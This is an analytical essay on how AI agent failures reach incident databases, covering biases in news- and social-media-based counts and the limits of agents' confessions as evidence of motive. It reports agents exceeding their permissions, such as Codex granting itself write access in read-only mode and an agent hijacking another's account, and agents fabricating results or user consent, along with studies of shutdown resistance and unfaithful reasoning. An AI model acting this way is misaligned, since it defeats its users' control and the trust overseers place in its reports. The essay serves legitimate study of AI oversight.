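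These were choices between two answers, based on a short description, which is very different from a three-hour coding session. But the method suggests that investigators could make better use of confessions by testing what they imply, without deciding whether to trust the agent. For example, "I thought it was the test database" implies that the agent would have stopped if the database had been clearly marked as live.

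Lindsey tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials where he had added nothing, it never claimed to detect a concept.

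In the experiment most relevant to confessions, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the forced word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Planting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which counts against the view that models have no access at all to such states. But Lindsey had planted that state, and the model invented a reason for having thought of bread.

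Opus 4.1 is also older than the Opus 4.6 that ran in the PocketOS case, and Lindsey thinks the ability may improve in later models, though he calls it highly unreliable for now. An agent's denial of a motive isn't conclusive either. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's inner layers could register a planted concept while its most likely answer was still "no".

Emotional claims, such as the Replit agent's statement that it panicked, deserve particular caution. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool did nothing useful but was described as clearing accumulated strain. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description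 had much less effect. Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were inaccurate or whether the wording changed some internal state that they reflected. Either way, the ratings depended more on the wording the models were given than on their progress, so an owner's furious messages might also affect what an agent says about its emotions.

The explanations discussed so far were demanded by somebody, unlike the separate confession output that OpenAI trained a model to produce in work from December 2025. Researchers can compare a trained confession with known misconduct, count the violations it misses and those it invents, and train the model to do better. Nobody has made that comparison for an apology that an angry customer extracts from an ordinary agent, so a low error rate for trained confessions would be little evidence that the apology is accurate.

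### Reasoning recorded before the act

A chain of thought written before the damage is better evidence than an apology written after it, because the user's accusation could not have shaped the chain of thought. If an agent writes, "The user said not to touch production, but the import is blocked, so I will delete the table anyway", and then deletes the table, that is strong evidence that it considered the rule before breaking it.

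If the agent's reasoning never mentions the rule, the case is harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on questions with hints attached. When a hint influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different scoring method put the average at 82.6%. By either measure, models fairly often leave out something that affected them, so an agent could be influenced by a rule, or by a wish to get around it, without writing that down.

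A model's reasoning can also show that what looked like defiance was confusion. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which models had reportedly resisted being shut down. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

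Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence than the model's reasoning alone, because it tests what the reasoning seemed to show. It still doesn't settle the motive. The model may have misjudged which instruction took priority, or it may have had a tendency to keep itself running that was too weak to override a clear order. Both explanations predict that a clear order would work.

### One log, two explanations

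An agent's log and apology can leave it unclear why the agent failed. In an invented example, a user tells an agent at 9:00 never to change the production database. At 11:40 a data import fails because an old table is in the way, and a minute later the agent deletes the table from production. The user writes, "I told you not to touch production. Why did you do it?" The agent apologizes, saying it knew about the instruction but put finishing the task first. The user posts the log and the apology.

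In one version of events, the software condensed the session at 11:15 into a summary that kept the import plan but left out the ban, so the model no longer had the ban in its input when it deleted the table. The user's complaint then mentioned the ban, and the model based its apology on that. In the other version, the model still had the ban, took it into account, and deleted the table anyway. The apology could be the same in both versions. The log on the user's screen would also be the same if it shows everything the user typed, including text the model no longer received.

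The most useful evidence would be the text that the software sent to the model at 11:41. If that text did not include the ban, the agent cannot have defied the ban, whatever it wrote later.

Even if the ban is still in the agent's context, the agent may have failed to use it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as ordinary, harmless text built up, some models became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following instructions to always do something. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule in 363 trials. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts a rule as forgotten if it has dropped out of the context, or if it is still there but newer material overshadows it.

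The investigator would next read the agent's reasoning from just before the deletion. If it mentions the ban and gives a reason for going ahead, that is evidence that the agent disregarded the ban. Otherwise, the best remaining test is to restore the session to 11:40 and rerun it many times, changing one thing at a time.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran this kind of test in simulated workplaces, using five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents had legitimate tasks that they could always finish without breaking a rule. In one comparison, the researchers gave them the full history, a summary that kept the limits on what they could do, or a summary that left those limits out. None of the agents took an unauthorised action when they had the full history or the summary with the limits, but 87% of runs ended in one when the limits were missing.

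The researchers wrote the faulty summaries on purpose, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how often real software loses a ban or how often agents then cause damage. But the experiment does provide a way to tell the explanations apart. In the invented case, if the deletions stop when the investigator puts the ban back into the summary, the missing ban caused them. If they continue even with the ban repeated immediately before the import and the database clearly marked as production, forgetting and confusion no longer explain them, and a disposition failure becomes the better explanation.

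Some results would be ambiguous. The ban might already have been in the text, two hours back, and the deletions might stop only when the investigator repeats it. One could call that forgetting or a tendency to neglect old rules. The experiment would not settle which, but it would show the developer what to fix.

Somebody could test the PocketOS agent's claim about its wrong guess by rerunning the same session on a copy, with the volume clearly labelled as production. If the guess was the reason, the agent should stop. It might still look for a token that nobody had given it for the job, which would need a separate explanation. Cursor and Anthropic are probably better placed to run the test than Crane, who has the confession.

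## How does a failure enter the record, and which kinds are lost?

Investigators can rerun a session only if they know something went wrong in it, and people outside the company concerned probably never learn of most failures. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a six-stage funnel. Someone must detect the harm and then attribute it to AI. A record of it must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

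Two invented failures would have very different chances of entering the public record. In the first, an agent deletes an online shop's customer database and writes an anguished confession when the owner asks why. In the second, an agent at another shop tidies the code that assigns orders to months and mishandles time zones. Some late-night orders are counted in the wrong month for five weeks, until the totals no longer match the bank statements and an accountant complains.

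### Two failures in the funnel

The first owner notices the failure within minutes because her shop stops working. The second owner learns of his only because somebody compared two sets of figures. If the error had been smaller, or had cancelled out over the year, probably nobody would have found it.

The deletion is also easy to attribute to AI, since the command is in the agent's session and the agent has admitted to it in writing. The faulty line in the monthly code is harder to attribute. By the time the accountant complains, several employees and agents have edited the code, and the version history shows the line under the name of the employee who approved it, so a programmer may well conclude that the employee was careless. But Mao and colleagues found that agents sometimes accept blame for faults they did not cause, so some failures with other causes may be recorded as AI failures.

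A screenshot of the confession is already a record. The bug leaves a ticket that reads "fix monthly totals", and the company may already have deleted the log of the session that produced the bug. Some industries deliberately collect reports of small failures. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation, which has mature confidential reporting systems, with healthcare AI and content moderation, where reporting is less standardised.

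Whether owners disclose a failure depends on their motives. The first owner is angry, and public attention may persuade her cloud provider to hurry, so she posts the screenshot. The second owner would gain nothing by announcing that his accounts were wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who collect cases of apparent misbehaviour by AI systems from posts on X, expect their cases to lean towards behaviour dramatic enough for somebody to post, though they did not measure this effect. They add that developers inside companies may not be free to share transcripts.

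*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 publicly known AI incidents, not just those involving agents, with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Yet for 67% of the incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, the filings did mention that type of risk. Companies are evidently much more willing to say that errors can happen than to report one that did. Such filings are for investors, and a company may announce a failure elsewhere. But these incidents were already public, so a bug that only the company knows about is presumably even less likely to appear in a filing.

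New laws will not add much to the public record. The EU AI Act requires some providers and users of AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty on the authorities to publish those reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so neither shop would have to report anything under them. These two laws also don't require public disclosure.

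A failure that its owner has made public still has to reach a database. AIID and AIM both rely mainly on news, so the first owner's post gets in most easily if journalists write about it. They are unlikely to write about a forum comment on monthly totals. Even a famous case can take months to be added. AIID dates the failure in Summer Yue's inbox to 23 February 2026, but Atherton lists it in the batch that the database added between May and July.

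At the last stage, the lost customer database counts as harm to property. The bug would probably fail AIID's test for harm.

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages multiply. If the deletion has a 75% chance of passing each of the six stages, it reaches the record about 18% of the time (0.75⁶). If the bug has a 40% chance at each stage, it reaches the record about 0.4% of the time. The deletion is then more than 40 times as likely to enter the record, even though its chance at each stage is less than twice the bug's.

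Failures are more likely to enter the record when they are sudden, visible and clearly connected with AI, whether or not the agent was defiant. The confession makes the failure easier to attribute, record and disclose, whatever the agent's reasons were.

Ordinary errors enter the record in large numbers when an institution finds them and writes them down. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, 19 are failures in legal filings, journalism and other formal documents, compared with 11 for agents and cybersecurity combined. At least nine of the 19 come from court cases, mostly because somebody filed citations or quotations that an AI system had invented. Agents' bugs have no equivalent of the courts, which check citations and publish their decisions.

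An ordinary error, like an act of defiance, can also enter the record because its severe consequences attract attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers call the system's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure around it.

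### How much does attention distort a record?

To measure what a news-based database misses, researchers need a second record that does not depend on news. No law requires such a record for ordinary agent failures, but California requires one for self-driving cars. Companies that test the cars on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and also report the miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with AIID's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025.

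AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts hardly rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers allowed for delays of up to six months, the highest correlation was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The state's record also showed shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that did not appear in AIID.

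Sean McGregor, one of the researchers who published this unflattering result, helps run AIID. Press attention explains only part of the gap. The state collects collisions under its own fixed criteria, while AIID covers harm or near harm and includes a few cases from outside California, so the two series would differ somewhat even if journalists covered every crash equally.

The cars are also only an analogy for software agents. A collision happens on a public street, usually with witnesses, while an agent's bug may be visible to nobody. News coverage may therefore be an even worse guide to agent failures, but Abraham and colleagues did not test that.

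Journalists' interests also change over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped AIID's news reports by subject. Robots were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018 and then declined, while reports on social effects grew, followed by reports on generative AI after the release of ChatGPT. The three business students interpreted the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalistic focus. That is plausible, but they had no separate count of robot accidents to check it against, and their work was not peer reviewed. They attributed a dip in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, so other apparent trends in the database may also reflect how the data were collected.

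The interests of AIID's editors also affect which failures enter the database, as Atherton's warning about the Kosovo cluster shows. If an editor spent a month searching for agents' confessions, the database would gain a cluster of them.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think that AIID suffers from both attention bias and growing underreporting as incidents become routine. They suspect that underreporting is the larger problem. If they are right, the tenth deleted database of a year may get less coverage than the first, even if the damage is worse.

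It is harder to show that a confession makes people share a story. The idea is plausible, because an anguished confession gives readers something to laugh at or get angry about, but the famous cases are poor evidence for it. A fair test would compare many posts about similar losses, with and without a confession, from people with similar numbers of followers.

### What publicity does to reports of side effects

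National drug safety databases are another analogy. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to them, but many do not, so the number of reports depends partly on how much people are thinking about the drug.

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients who took the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the reports of suspected reactions that followed in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. There were 6 a month before media coverage began. The average rose to about 26 while newspapers ran stories about unhappy patients and to about 79 during four months of television coverage, although individual months varied widely. Afterwards the reports fell to roughly their old level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to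 24.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to a nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects begin to feel them or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. Some of the extra reports may therefore describe real suffering that the publicity caused. The analogy with agents is weak here, since a news story about one company's agent is unlikely to make another company's agent delete a database. But users who have read a famous confession know they can ask an agent for one, so publicity could increase the number of confessions, and of people who post them, while the number of failures stays the same.

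France had a still larger wave of reports in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale amid wide media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in a year, and researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation and found none.

*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* shows a similar pattern by comparing voluntary reports with a more systematic source, a study that followed patients in hospital emergency departments. The voluntary reports often concerned drugs that were new or had been in the news. News coverage may not be the only reason, because regulators also ask doctors to watch new drugs closely.

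Publicity does not always have this effect. In the US database, reports increased after 21 of 100 real safety alerts and after 25 of 100 sham alerts that researchers used for comparison. But an official alert is very different from a television news story about a distressed patient. MacKrill and colleagues think television had a stronger effect than print because viewers could identify with the patients they saw. An agent's confession on social media is probably more like the television story than the alert.

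The drug studies make it plausible that publicity could multiply reports of agent failures several times over. They don't show how large the effect would be for agents, because programmers may not report a lost database in the same way that patients report a headache.

### When a count becomes an incident

News about AI failures can itself enter the record as a failure. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted over 300 reported cases in July in which AI systems had escaped control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. AIM turned newspaper coverage of the figure into an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. AIM's language model classified it as an incident because the article "clearly describes multiple realized harms". The new event was the publication of a statistic,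 though the harms may well have been real.

AIM had done the same with a study of nearly 700 cases by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) groups 15 articles about the study, seven of them in Greek, as one incident. The model labelled 14 of the articles as incidents and the other as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported, although it covered the same study. In its explanation for another article, the model wrote that AI systems "deliberately disobey user instructions", a claim about motive that it based only on a news article.

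Such entries can make a total too low or too high. Someone who adds up AIM's incidents counts the nearly 700 cases as one, and counts some of them again if AIM has also listed them separately.

News outlets also repeat claims from the databases. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post by Atherton called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, citing a "study" in its headline. Because AIM collects news articles, a remark on the AIID blog could in principle be repeated in the news and then recorded in AIM as an incident.

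### A thousand invented failures

The effects of selection and mislabelling are easiest to separate with numbers. In the formula already given for the size of the record,

recorded count = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

the reporting probability is the chance of passing all six stages. In the following example, every number is invented. Exposure and failure rate together produce 1,000 agent failures in a year, of which 950 are competence failures and 50 are disposition failures. After 95 of the 950 competence failures, the agent writes a dramatic confession in which it wrongly says that it defied its instructions. These 95 cases and all the disposition failures have a 20% chance of entering the record. The remaining failures have a 0.5% chance.

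| Kind of failure | Number | Reporting probability | Expected cases in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, no dramatic confession | 855 | 0.5% | 4.3 |
| Competence, dramatic confession | 95 | 20% | 19 |
| Disposition | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 33.3 |

Disposition failures make up 5% of all failures but 30% of the record, because a disposition failure has a 20% chance of entering the record, while the average competence failure has a chance of about 2.5%.

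A reader who believes every confession will see defiance in 29 of the 33 cases, or 87%. The increase from 30% is due to mislabelling, since the 19 additional cases are real failures that the reader attributes to the wrong cause. If investigators correctly identified the cause of every recorded case, they could bring the figure back to 30%, but not down to 5%, because they would still see only the failures that somebody had reported.

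The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one part of the example. "Apparent share" again means the share a reader would find if they believed every confession and recognised every real disposition failure.

| Assumption | Expected cases | True disposition share of the record | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33 | 30% | 87% |
| Failures without special appeal have a 5% reporting probability | 72 | 14% | 40% |
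| All failures have the same reporting probability of 3.3% | 33 | 5% | 14.5% |
| Only a confession raises reporting, and 10% of each kind have one | 25 | 5% | 83% |
| No competence failure comes with a confession of defiance | 15 | 68% | 68% |
| Half of the competence failures come with one | 107 | 9% | 98% |
| Disposition failures have a 0.5% reporting probability | 24 | 1% | 82% |

Selection doesn't distort the mix of causes in the record if all failures have the same chance of entering it. The mix is also right in the fourth row, where a confession makes a case 40 times as likely to enter, because agents that blundered confess as often as agents that defied their users. The extra attention that confessions attract is therefore not enough to show that the record contains too many disposition failures. It would contain too many only if disposition failures got more attention on average than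 competence failures, either because their agents confess more often or because the defiance is noticeable in some other way.

When agents that only blundered confess to defiance, the recorded cases can become more representative while the public's understanding of them gets much worse. Without any such confessions, 68% of the record would be disposition failures, and readers would interpret every case correctly. If half of the competence failures came with such a confession, many more blunders would enter the record and the share of disposition failures would fall to 9%, but readers would mistake nearly all of those blunders for defiance.

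Mislabelling disappears if readers do not take confessions as evidence of motive. In the original example, if readers believed only half of the 19 false confessions, the apparent share would fall from 87% to 59%. That may be more realistic, since some well-known confessions, such as Gemini CLI's "gross incompetence", already describe an error.

In the last row, disposition failures are as hard to notice as ordinary bugs. They then make up a smaller share of the record than of all failures, so the record understates real defiance even though four in five of its cases look like defiance.

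Publicity can also change the number of recorded cases from one year to the next. If a few famous cases raised the reporting probability from 20% to 40%, the record would grow from 33 cases to 62 with no increase in failures.

Without knowing how likely each kind of failure is to be reported, we can conclude very little from the record about the true mix of failures. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends a method by Manski that gives the range of answers compatible with the data when nothing is known about the unreported cases. Suppose investigators have correctly classified all 33 recorded failures, ten of them as disposition failures, and know that another 967 went unreported. The true share of disposition failures could then be anywhere from 1%, if none of the 967 was one, to about 98%, if all of them were. A random sample of the unreported failures would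 narrow this range much faster than more reports would.

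## What does the largest count of "scheming" incidents measure?

The largest public count of apparent defiance by AI systems comes from social media posts rather than news reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, searches X for posts in which people show what an AI system did. In the Observatory's first study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 "scheming-related incidents" between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

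This figure counts 698 "scheming-related" incidents, a broader category than scheming. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both concealment and an aim that differs from what the user or developer wanted. A scheming-related incident may show only one of these, and the misalignment can be a single action that departs from what the user asked for. An agent that openly deletes a folder its owner wanted to keep could qualify, possibly even if it did not know the owner wanted it. The category therefore overlaps with disposition failures but is not the same.

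### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers first searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 basic terms. Some, such as "disobey", "sabotage" and "without permission", suggest defiance. Others, such as "glitch", "hallucinate" and "malfunction", could just as easily match posts about ordinary errors. The reaction terms include "terrifying", "holy shit", "skynet" and a skull emoji.

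A cheaper, less capable language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to examine. Opus read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the strength of the evidence that scheming-related behaviour had occurred, from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
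|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

To score 5, a post must give clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than a mundane one. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour can be minor, or the post's credibility can be open to some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and only the matplotlib attack scored 8. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have reduced the count to 182.

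### Why the count cannot give the ratio of defiance to error

The researchers deliberately kept ordinary errors out of the count. They told Opus to score a false statement above 0 only if there was evidence that it served some strategy, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This is a sensible rule for finding scheming, but it leaves no matching count of ordinary errors, so we can't use the 698 incidents to work out what share of failures involved scheming.

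The roughly 182,500 screened posts that scored below 5 include jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias, and cases where a user tricked the system into misbehaving. Because these posts are not all competence failures, the 0.5% of screened posts that passed is not an estimate of how often failures involve defiance.

Opus also had to mark whether each post it scored described a mundane error. If the researchers published the number of posts with that mark, we would have a rough count of the errors the same search found. But the search favours dramatic failures, because it only matches posts that contain an image or a chat link. The shop owner whose customer database was deleted can post an image of the agent's confession, while the owner whose monthly totals were wrong could only describe the bug in words, so the search would miss that post.

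The researchers also told Opus to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, either in a screenshot or behind a chat link. They mention one exception, in which an agent reportedly published malicious software packages and the evidence was an email exchange. A confession easily meets the transcript requirement because it is text that fits in a screenshot. The Observatory is therefore probably more likely to find a failure that comes with a confession than a similar one without it, although nobody has measured the difference.

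### How the researchers guarded against exaggeration

The Observatory does more than count frightened people, because the researchers told Opus to "score the behaviour, not the reaction". An alarmed caption could help a post get into the search results but should not have raised its score. A calm post could also get in if it contained a word such as "delete" or "ignore". Opus also had to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two.

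Some of the evidence may also be fake. According to the researchers, users can doctor a screenshot but not a link to a shared chat. However, the links mostly cover chatbots, while agents that run commands usually appear in screenshots. The researchers told Opus to mark down implausible evidence and exclude memes, promotions and scams, but they accept that some false reports may remain.

To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Nine models then scored the same posts three times each. Opus came closest to the experts' consensus, with an agreement of 0.77, and its scores changed least between runs. This made it a reasonable substitute for an expert on these posts.

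But the researchers had chosen those posts to include both examples of each behaviour and posts with no sign of scheming. People agree more easily on clear cases than on borderline ones, and nearly three-quarters of the final incidents are at the threshold. The researchers do not report how often the experts and Opus agreed on whether a post belonged above or below it.

Even a very low error rate could matter, because so few posts are relevant. If Opus wrongly gave a score of 5 or higher to 0.2% of the posts that should have scored lower, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test with 52 posts is far too small to rule that out.

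The experts and Opus could also all give a post the same high score and still be wrong about the cause of the incident, for example if the post contains a false confession.

### How well did the researchers remove duplicates?

A simple count of posts would have been misleading, because 112 of the 895 posts concerned Summer Yue's deleted emails. The researchers counted those 112 as one incident, which accounts for more than half of the posts they removed as duplicates.

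The software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, as long as their wording overlapped a little. This left 690 groups. The researchers reviewed those with three or more posts, combining two groups about the matplotlib attack and splitting a group of six posts about Claude deleting data. The split looks right because the six users had lost different things, including a downloads folder, bookmarks and recorded calls.

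A similar decision about Replit looks wrong. The researchers counted five posts as five incidents, but by their own descriptions, two of the posts concern a production database deleted during a code freeze, and another two concern a codebase that Replit's agent wiped during a test run. The fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several agents. The five posts therefore seem to contain only two separate Replit incidents.

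The database deletion also appears to be Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, about three months before the study period began. If so, the count includes it twice because different people posted about it again in October and December.

Three extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but they raise doubts about the review that was supposed to catch this kind of mistake. The researchers call the review manual, but they list Opus, the same model that scored the posts, as the software for that step. They did not review groups of one or two posts, so other retellings may have been counted as separate incidents. The software may also have merged some different events, and the researchers accept that the true number could be slightly higher or lower.

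### Do the incidents show defiance?

The count includes several of the best-known cases, some of which look like competence failures. In summarizing Yue's case, the researchers write that the agent ignored her commands to stop and later acknowledged violating her instructions, but they leave out her explanation that the software had dropped the original instruction.

They also describe the loss of the DataTalks.Club system as a misaligned action, although Alexey Grigorev watched the agent announce the command, let it run and blamed himself. By their account of the Antigravity case, the agent misinterpreted an instruction to clear a cache. Telling Opus to assume a mundane error when in doubt did not keep these cases out of the count.

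Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms are hard to verify as scheming, and that limited capability may explain them better. Their examples are the database deletions, the outage involving Amazon's Kiro, and a loss of cryptocurrency. In the cryptocurrency case, a user asked an agent that controlled a token's treasury for a small sum. The agent sent him 5.2% of all the tokens, worth about $270,000, and the price fell by 60%. The researchers attribute the loss partly to the agent's poor resistance to manipulation.

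The most serious case the researchers mention is a lawsuit that links an OpenAI chatbot to a murder-suicide and alleges that it encouraged a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs. They say it is not clear that the chatbot understood that its behaviour was misaligned, and without that understanding the case would not be a disposition failure.

Many of the less severe cases include a confession from the agent. The researchers use 26 separate cases to illustrate different behaviours, and seven of their summaries include the system's admission or its explanation of its motive. One agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Another said it had made up the performance of a trading strategy "to sound authoritative". The researchers think actual scheming appears most clearly in what they call strategic deception, and four of their eight examples of it include such a statement.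 As with other confessions, the evidence for the motive is the agent's own account.

Other examples don't rely on an agent's confession. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. It noted the restriction in its reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord, so it took over a second agent's account and kept posting. Google's Gemini, restricted to planning, reportedly started a separate agent that could edit code.

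If these reports are accurate, forgetting is a poor explanation, especially for Codex, which mentioned the rule just before breaking it. The researchers advise caution when the main evidence for an incident is a model's written reasoning, since that may not reflect what caused the behavior. But in the Codex case the action fits the reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that every famous act of defiance was a mistake.

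Such cases help to answer critics who argued that earlier research on scheming, which came mostly from experiments, relied on situations contrived to provoke bad behaviour. A CLTR policy manager told Eastern Eye (2026) that people sometimes believe misaligned behaviour happens only in tests, and the Observatory's examples are good evidence against that belief.

The critics also argued that showing what a model can do differs from showing what it tends to do, and the Observatory helps much less with this objection. To estimate a tendency, researchers would also need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot supply that number.

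Some later cases are harder to classify. An unsigned digest, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, lists agents that invented a user's consent or imitated the user's writing to produce destructive commands. In a similar case from the first study, Claude wrote a message authorising the release of a website, acted on it, and then claimed the user had sent it.

That could be deception, or it could be a fault in which the model, which works by continuing text, wrote the user's next message by mistake and then treated it as real. A screenshot might not show which it was.

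The researchers expect mundane explanations to become less plausible as models improve, because a more capable model should misread fewer instructions. This is a fair point, but it applies less to cases like Yue's, where the model had probably lost the instruction rather than misread it.

### Do news-based databases miss scheming?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the usual databases contain too few scheming incidents, which is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that defiance is overrepresented. They argue that journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, while many scheming incidents are technical and do little damage. They report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had only a small fraction of their cases but give no figure. The gap was still large in the summer of 2026. Atherton reports 148 new AIID incidents of all kinds from May to July, while the Observatory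 counted more than 300 in July alone.

Much of this gap comes from the definitions. AIID requires harm or near harm, whereas most of the harms in the Observatory's first study were limited, mild or easy to reverse. Suppose an agent changes the code of a live website after its user told it not to, and the user reverses the change a minute later. The Observatory could count this case, but AIID would probably reject it, like the programmer's bug, because it involved no harm or near harm.

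AIID could contain few cases of scheming and still overstate defiance relative to error. If it missed 95% of disposition failures and 99.9% of competence failures, for example, defiance would be heavily overrepresented even though most cases of it were missing. The researchers' argument is about how many cases the database misses, so it leaves open whether defiance is overrepresented among the cases recorded.

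The two collections label their incidents differently. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which draws on AIID, the overwhelming majority of incidents in the category for AI system failures and limitations are classed as a lack of capability or robustness. Nearly everything in the Observatory's data looks like misalignment or concealment, because the researchers excluded whatever did not. AIID has no such rule, so MIT's result is somewhat more informative about the mix of causes. But the tracker covers AI systems of every kind, and its classifier depends on what journalists wrote about the cause.

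### Did scheming-related incidents really increase fivefold?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. They checked whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. Posts that passed screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. CLTR called the trend "striking" in its launch statement, as it appears in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, and noted that it coincided with the release of more capable and more agentic models.

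If the proportion of screened posts that counted as incidents had stayed the same, the last period would have had about 111 incidents instead of 319. A general increase in discussion therefore cannot account for the difference. Neither can a constant rate of scoring mistakes, because the number of mistakes would also have risen only about 1.7 times. The daily average rose from 2 to 10, far too large a change to be chance. The estimates imply growth of about 27% a month after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of posts, compared with 47% before.

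But the number of screened posts does not measure how much people use agents or how likely a user is to post a clear screenshot after seeing a failure. Either could have grown faster than general discussion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes, along with more capable models and a greater tendency to misbehave.

A count is the product of exposure, failure rate and reporting probability, so many combinations of changes in the three could raise it 4.9 times. Each row of this table gives an invented example.

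| Growth in exposure | Growth in reporting probability | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.96 times | None |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.7 times as high |
| 5 times | 1.4 times | 30% lower |

In the first row, agents are no more likely to misbehave than before. In the second they are much more likely to, and in the third they are less likely to. The Observatory's data are consistent with all three.

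If the probability that an incident was reported grew as fast as the number of screened posts, the remaining increase of about 2.9 times must come from agent use and the failure rate combined. The failure rate could have stayed the same only if agent use nearly tripled in about four months. That is possible, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study, but the researchers had no usage figures to check it.

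The timing of the increase also suggests that reporting changed. In the days between the first 32 and the last 32, the Observatory found an average of 3.6 incidents a day, so much of the increase came late. The matplotlib attack and the incident with Yue's inbox both became famous in those last 32 days. The researchers removed repeated accounts of these stories, but not posts by people who had read them and then photographed their own agent's misbehaviour.

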